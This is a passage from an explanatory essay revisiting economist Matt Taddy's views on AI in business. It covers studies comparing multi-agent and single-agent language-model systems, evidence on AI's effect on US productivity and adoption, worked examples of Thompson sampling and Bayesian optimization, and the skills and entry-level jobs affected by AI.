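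Taddy argued against leaving all this to the machine. One of his slides said "Don't re-learn things you already know with baby AI". If an expert already knows how a market works, a firm wastes data and time by training a model to learn it. This argument was more persuasive when each firm trained its own small models. A firm that uses a large language model doesn't need to teach it English or basic economics, because the developer has already done that.

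The products companies sell still have parts, however. A customer-service agent needs a way to retrieve the customer's records, tools for changing a booking, rules on refunds, and checks to stop it from giving money to the wrong person. Somebody who knows the business has to provide these. Taddy's domain structure is therefore still needed, but much of it now lies in the tools and rules around the model rather than in how the prediction problem is divided.

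A related question is whether several agents that divide up a task do better than one agent working alone. To test this, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one single-agent and four multi-agent designs across 260 configurations, with the same tools, instructions and computing budgets. The largest gain from using multiple agents was on financial analysis, where a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent in relative terms (for example, about 54% instead of 30%). The largest loss was on a planning task in a game, where agents working independently scored 70% lower than a single agent.

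The difference fits the structure of the tasks. Agents can work on separate parts of a financial analysis and combine the results, but in a plan each step depends on the ones before it. An agent working alone can refer to everything it has done, while agents in a team have to pass each other summaries, which lose some detail. Mistakes can also spread, and by Kim and colleagues' measure, independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work.

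Extra agents also tended to lower the score once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. If that holds generally, splitting up the work becomes less useful as models improve, which is a problem for Taddy. The evidence for the exact threshold is fairly weak, though. Yang and Shi (2026) note in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that the statistical relationship behind it doesn't hold after one of the standard corrections.

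Yang and Shi ran their own test on customer service, one of Taddy's examples of a problem that people should divide up. They simulated about 7,950 conversations with customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company, comparing a single agent with a team of three that ran on the same model. In the team, one agent talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. The team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 44 points. It did worse in 12 of the 13 comparisons that met the basic validity checks and tied in the other. When the researchers removed the limit on how much text the agents could generate, the team at best matched the single agent, and it generated 5.5 times as much text to do so.

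Part of this gap may come from a bad division of the work. The planning agent never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent failed to carry out about three quarters of its orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi disclose the flaw and built a fix, but they didn't repeat the full experiment with it. They also cite another 2026 study in which a more specialised component, which checked an agent's actions against the conversation, improved the agent's reliability on airline tasks by 6 to 12 points.

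In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), small models consistently did worse in teams than alone. Larger models improved as agents were added, up to a certain number, after which their scores on reasoning tasks fell sharply.

In all these experiments, unlike in Taddy's design, every member of the team is a copy of a general model that could attempt the whole job. Each of Maluuba's lookup tables could only find the way to a single spot in the maze, so Maluuba had to combine its components to get a player at all. A firm that divides work among language models could instead give it all to one of them, so the division has to save more work than coordination adds.

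It can do so when a computer can check the pieces. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs together with proofs that they are correct. When the system split a problem into subgoals, it was worth continuing a single attempt until it had made about 1,200 calls to the model. When agents worked through the problem in sequence, it was better to start a fresh attempt after about 22 calls.

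## What Taddy said about productivity, firms and skills

Companies build AI systems to get more done with the same staff and equipment. When Taddy wrote his chapter, he didn't think this was happening yet. Businesses were still waiting for complete solutions that made them more productive, and AI had succeeded mostly in board games and video games. In a footnote, he made an exception for web search, which he considered "effectively solved".

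He doesn't explain the exception, but a search company has most of what he thought other businesses lacked. Unlike a manufacturer that sells turbines to 40 customers, it gets feedback on every query by recording which result each user clicks, and it can try a different order of results on a few users at almost no cost.

Taddy thought the situation was changing, because companies such as Microsoft and Amazon were producing "semi-autonomous systems" for real business problems. He didn't say when the gains would arrive.

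### Two explanations for the delay

Taddy blames the slow gains from machine learning on a shortage of finished products. Somebody has to impose structure on a business problem before machine learning can solve it, and few people had done so. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson put more weight on the firms that use the technology, which have to reorganise before they gain much from it.

Reorganising can lower a firm's measured productivity before raising it. A firm with 100 employees might produce $10 million of goods a year, or $100,000 per employee. If it moves ten of them to cleaning up its records and redesigning the work around a new AI system, and sales fall to $9 million, output per employee drops to $90,000. The ten have built something valuable, but statisticians count only the goods. If the redesigned firm sells $11.5 million two years later with the same staff, its productivity seems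 to have risen by 28%. Measured growth is therefore too low while firms are reorganising and too high afterwards.

If the obstacle is a lack of good products, a firm should gain soon after it buys one. If the obstacle is organisation, firms with the same software should get very different results, and those changing the most may look worse for a while.

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb developed the second explanation in their 2022 book *Power and Prediction*, which distinguishes point solutions from system solutions. A point solution improves one step without changing anything around it. A shop that predicts which shoes customers will return could use the forecast to decide how many people should unpack returns on Monday. A system solution only works if other parts of the organisation change too. The same shop could send uncertain customers two sizes and collect the pair that doesn't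 fit, but it would then need more stock, different packaging and a new contract with its delivery company.

Taddy's complete business solution is still a point solution if the rest of the company works as before. For example, a program could handle refunds from the first message to the payment, which is a whole business task, without changing how the company does anything else. A firm could therefore have the solution Taddy was waiting for and see only a small gain.

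Many economists now accept some version of the lag argument. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes large gains on certain tasks but a minimal effect on the whole economy. Its committee considered this normal while few firms had adopted AI, and expected the full benefits to take time and complementary investment. But the argument can excuse almost any disappointing figure, since a defender can always reply that firms haven't finished reorganising. A fair test would compare firms that redesigned their work around AI with similar firms that only bought the tools.

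### The productivity record

American labour productivity, meaning output per hour of work, has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, found only limited support for attributing the rise to AI. Industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth, but a small group of industries produced most of the gains, and differences in AI adoption explained little of the overall shift.

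In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and two colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board also judge AI's effect on total productivity to be small so far. They think the recent pickup mostly reflects factors already at work before generative AI spread. They still expect large and lasting effects, because they believe AI meets all the criteria for a general-purpose technology. They published the paper on 12 November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, so their findings are not conclusive about how more recent models have affected productivity.

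In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) is slightly more hopeful. He believes that AI is beginning to raise productivity a little, though he calls the signs "debatable and not large". He separates this from the effect of companies' spending on AI. Using the Federal Reserve's macroeconomic model, he estimates that building data centres has raised American output by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment goes on imports. Including the stock-market boom brings the figure to 0.6%. Neither figure measures the productivity gains Taddy was waiting for, since building a data centre adds to demand whether or not anyone later works faster because of it.

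There is a clearer sign in the information sector. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity there has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. The sector includes software publishers, whose programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. But it is hard to tell how much of the growth comes from using AI and how much from selling it. Carollo and colleagues note that the companies that make AI models now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

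The total is small partly because most people don't use AI much. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. That is double the 9% that Baily and his co-authors cited earlier that year, although part of the rise may come from a change in the Bureau's method in late 2025. About 41% of individuals were using generative AI for work by November 2025.

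Daily use is much rarer. 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve paper, puts the paper's figure at about 10% of workers. If each of them got 10% more done and nobody else did, output per worker would rise by 1%. Spread over three years, that is about 0.3% a year, and productivity growth often changes by more than that for other reasons. Economists could therefore have trouble detecting the overall gain even if individual users gain a lot.

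Firms also tend to use AI in only a few departments, such as IT, marketing and finance. Use in research and development is still fairly low, 金融界 reports, even though new inventions could be AI's most important contribution to growth. The technology itself doesn't seem to be holding research departments back. Carollo and colleagues cite the recent apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that AI already seems to be speeding up research.

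Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical American firms, who reported that AI had made their companies more productive and expected larger gains to come. The measured gains were smaller than the ones executives perceived. The gap could reflect the lag that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe, in which useful changes haven't yet shown up in sales figures, or the executives could be too optimistic about a tool they chose to buy.

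According to Baslandze and colleagues, the gains came mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. But in 2022 Taddy told a business audience to use machine learning on their cost structure first, because costs offer "a lot of clear metrics", as FreightWaves reported. Both can be right, because a firm can easily tell whether a cost project has worked, which makes it a good first project even if the larger gains are elsewhere.

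### Data and experiments

Taddy thought companies with a lot of data had a head start, especially in conversational AI. Such a system has to understand ordinary language before it can deal with a complaint about a late parcel, so he expected the owners of search engines and social networks to have "a large technological advantage" in this area.

This was about half right. Carollo and colleagues name five laboratories that dominate AI development in the United States. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have a search engine or a social network behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic started with neither, but by November 2026 they had the two highest-scoring models. Developers could get much of the text they needed from the public internet.

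In any case, Taddy thought that existing data only gives a system a "warm start". After that it has to learn from its own experiments, and Thompson sampling is his main example of how a computer does this without wasting too many attempts. In the earlier example, visitors to a website had clicked on advertisement A 10 times in 100 showings and never on B in 10. Starting from equally likely click rates, the computer describes what it has learned about each advertisement with a probability distribution:

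click rate ~ Beta(1 + clicks, 1 + showings without a click)

This gives Beta(11, 91) for A, with an average of about 11%, and Beta(1, 11) for B, with an average of about 8%. B's distribution is much wider because only ten people have seen it. For each new visitor, the computer draws one random click rate from each distribution and shows the advertisement with the higher draw. If it draws 10% for A and 14% for B, the visitor sees B. Over many visitors, B is shown to its 30% share of them without anyone calculating that share. After another 20 showings of B without a click, B's distribution is concentrated near zero, and B has the higher draw only about 5% of the time.

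Regret is the reward a site gives up while learning which advertisement works best. For each visitor, it is the reward from the best advertisement minus the reward from the one the site showed. If the true click rates are 10% for A and 4% for B, and a click earns $1, each showing of B costs the site 6 cents on average, or $1.80 over 30 showings.

A shop that is choosing a price has a whole range of options, and for such cases Taddy describes a method called Bayesian optimization. The computer scores each untested price by its expected improvement:

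expected improvement = average of max(0, profit at the new price − best profit so far)

Suppose the best profit so far is $100 a day. One new price would almost certainly bring in $101, so its expected improvement is $1. Another is equally likely to bring in $80 or $116. Its average is only $98, but its expected improvement is half of $16, or $8, so the computer tries it first. The shop loses $20 once if the result is bad, but can keep the price if it is good.

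Taddy noted that these methods put a dollar value on each new piece of data. Suppose the site knows that A's click rate is 10%, while B's is equally likely to be 4% or 14%. B's average is 9%, so without more information the site should show A to all of its next 10,000 visitors. If it tries B once, there is a 9% chance of a click, which would raise the estimate for B to about 11.8%. The site would then switch to B and expect to earn $178 more from the 10,000 visitors. If there is no click, it stays with A. The observation is therefore worth about 9% of $178, or $16, and costs about a cent to collect.

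With only 100 visitors to come, the same observation is worth 16 cents. If a contract obliges the site to show A whatever happens, the observation is worth nothing. This is what Taddy means by "the value of data is only defined in a specific context". He raised the point when discussing proposals to pay people for the data they produce, such as Jaron Lanier's idea of treating data as labour. He suggested that anyone designing such a market should look at how working AI systems already value data.

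His argument applies best to data from experiments. The owner of a large collection of text can sell it to a company that trains a general model, and thousands of firms may then use that model for purposes the owner never heard of. The text is still valuable only because of those uses, but the owner and the company can agree on a price without knowing them in advance.

Taddy tried to apply these ideas at Amazon when he ran its own-label products. Amazon had a head start because it already had a very large number of customer reviews. He told Amazon Science that he wanted machine learning to find quality problems in the reviews quickly and pass them to the manufacturers, who could then improve the product and wait for the next reviews. He told the 2022 conference that firms should send what they learn back to production, because otherwise information flows in only one direction and nobody finds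 out whether a change worked.

### The skills he thought would be scarce

Taddy expected that as machine-learning tools became cheap, the scarce skill would be breaking a messy business problem into parts that the tools can solve. He thought economists were well placed for this because many of them already work that way. To predict how many commuters would use a new bus route, for example, an economist might assume that people weigh time against cost, estimate those weights from their current journeys and apply them to the new route. In an AI system, deep neural networks would do the estimating and could run their own experiments.

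He made the same case in his 2019 interview with Amazon Science and added that economists who join Amazon needn't be experts in machine learning. Some work as what he called "science product managers", who turn a business problem into clear requirements. Applied scientists then turn the requirements into methods, and software engineers build the product.

Taddy's view of the ideal recruit seems to have shifted a little. In the chapter he wrote that AI would need "interdisciplinary pioneers" who combine economics, statistics and machine learning. Around 2022 he told Amazon Science that he had never found one person with all of these skills in equal measure. He preferred a team in which some members were stronger in algorithms, others in measuring uncertainty and others in working out causes. He said such teams had become easier to run because economists and machine-learning specialists now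 shared a vocabulary.

Taddy's latest available remarks on AI are from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and he doesn't discuss generative AI in them. He assumed that a person would divide up the problem, but today's models can sometimes do that themselves. If they can also write the code and run the regressions, economists may have less to offer than he expected.

Furman's study of the data-centre boom gives some idea of what would be left for them. The website that published it also has a simulator that lets any visitor run the Federal Reserve's model to see the effects of a tax cut or an oil-price spike. The simulator makes the calculation easy, but Furman still had to decide what to calculate. He treated construction and the stock market as separate causes, left out any gains in productivity and warned that he was relying on a single model. A visitor who entered the full cost of the data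 centres and forgot about imports would get a much larger effect, and nothing on the screen would show that it was wrong. An AI model with enough economics might avoid that mistake, so the example shows only that these choices matter, not that people will always make them better than AI.

Checking an answer is also harder in business than in mathematics. As Taddy found with his beer data, no program can confirm that a price elasticity is correct. An AI system could run an experiment to check it, but an experiment tests only the measure that somebody has chosen.

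Taddy gave the 2022 audience an example of how a company can choose the wrong measure for a system to optimize. Customers return clothes and expensive items most often, so a system told to reduce the return rate would recommend that Amazon stop selling them. Amazon instead compared each item's return rate with the rate it expected for that item. In a made-up example, a dress with a 24% return rate is doing well if 30% is normal for dresses, while a battery with a 5% return rate is doing badly if 2% is normal for batteries. According to FreightWaves, Taddy was more interested in what customers did next and whether they stayed with Amazon for the long term.

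Early evidence from the job market partly supports his emphasis on knowing the business. After large language models appeared, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. According to 金融界, Carollo and colleagues cite this result and attribute it mainly to reduced hiring rather than mass layoffs. They suggest that beginners do more of the simple, standardised work, while experienced employees know things about their field and company that AI can't easily replace. They still describe the overall effect on jobs as small and mixed. If firms keep hiring fewer beginners, however, they will eventually run short of experienced staff too, because people learn how a business works mostly by working in it.
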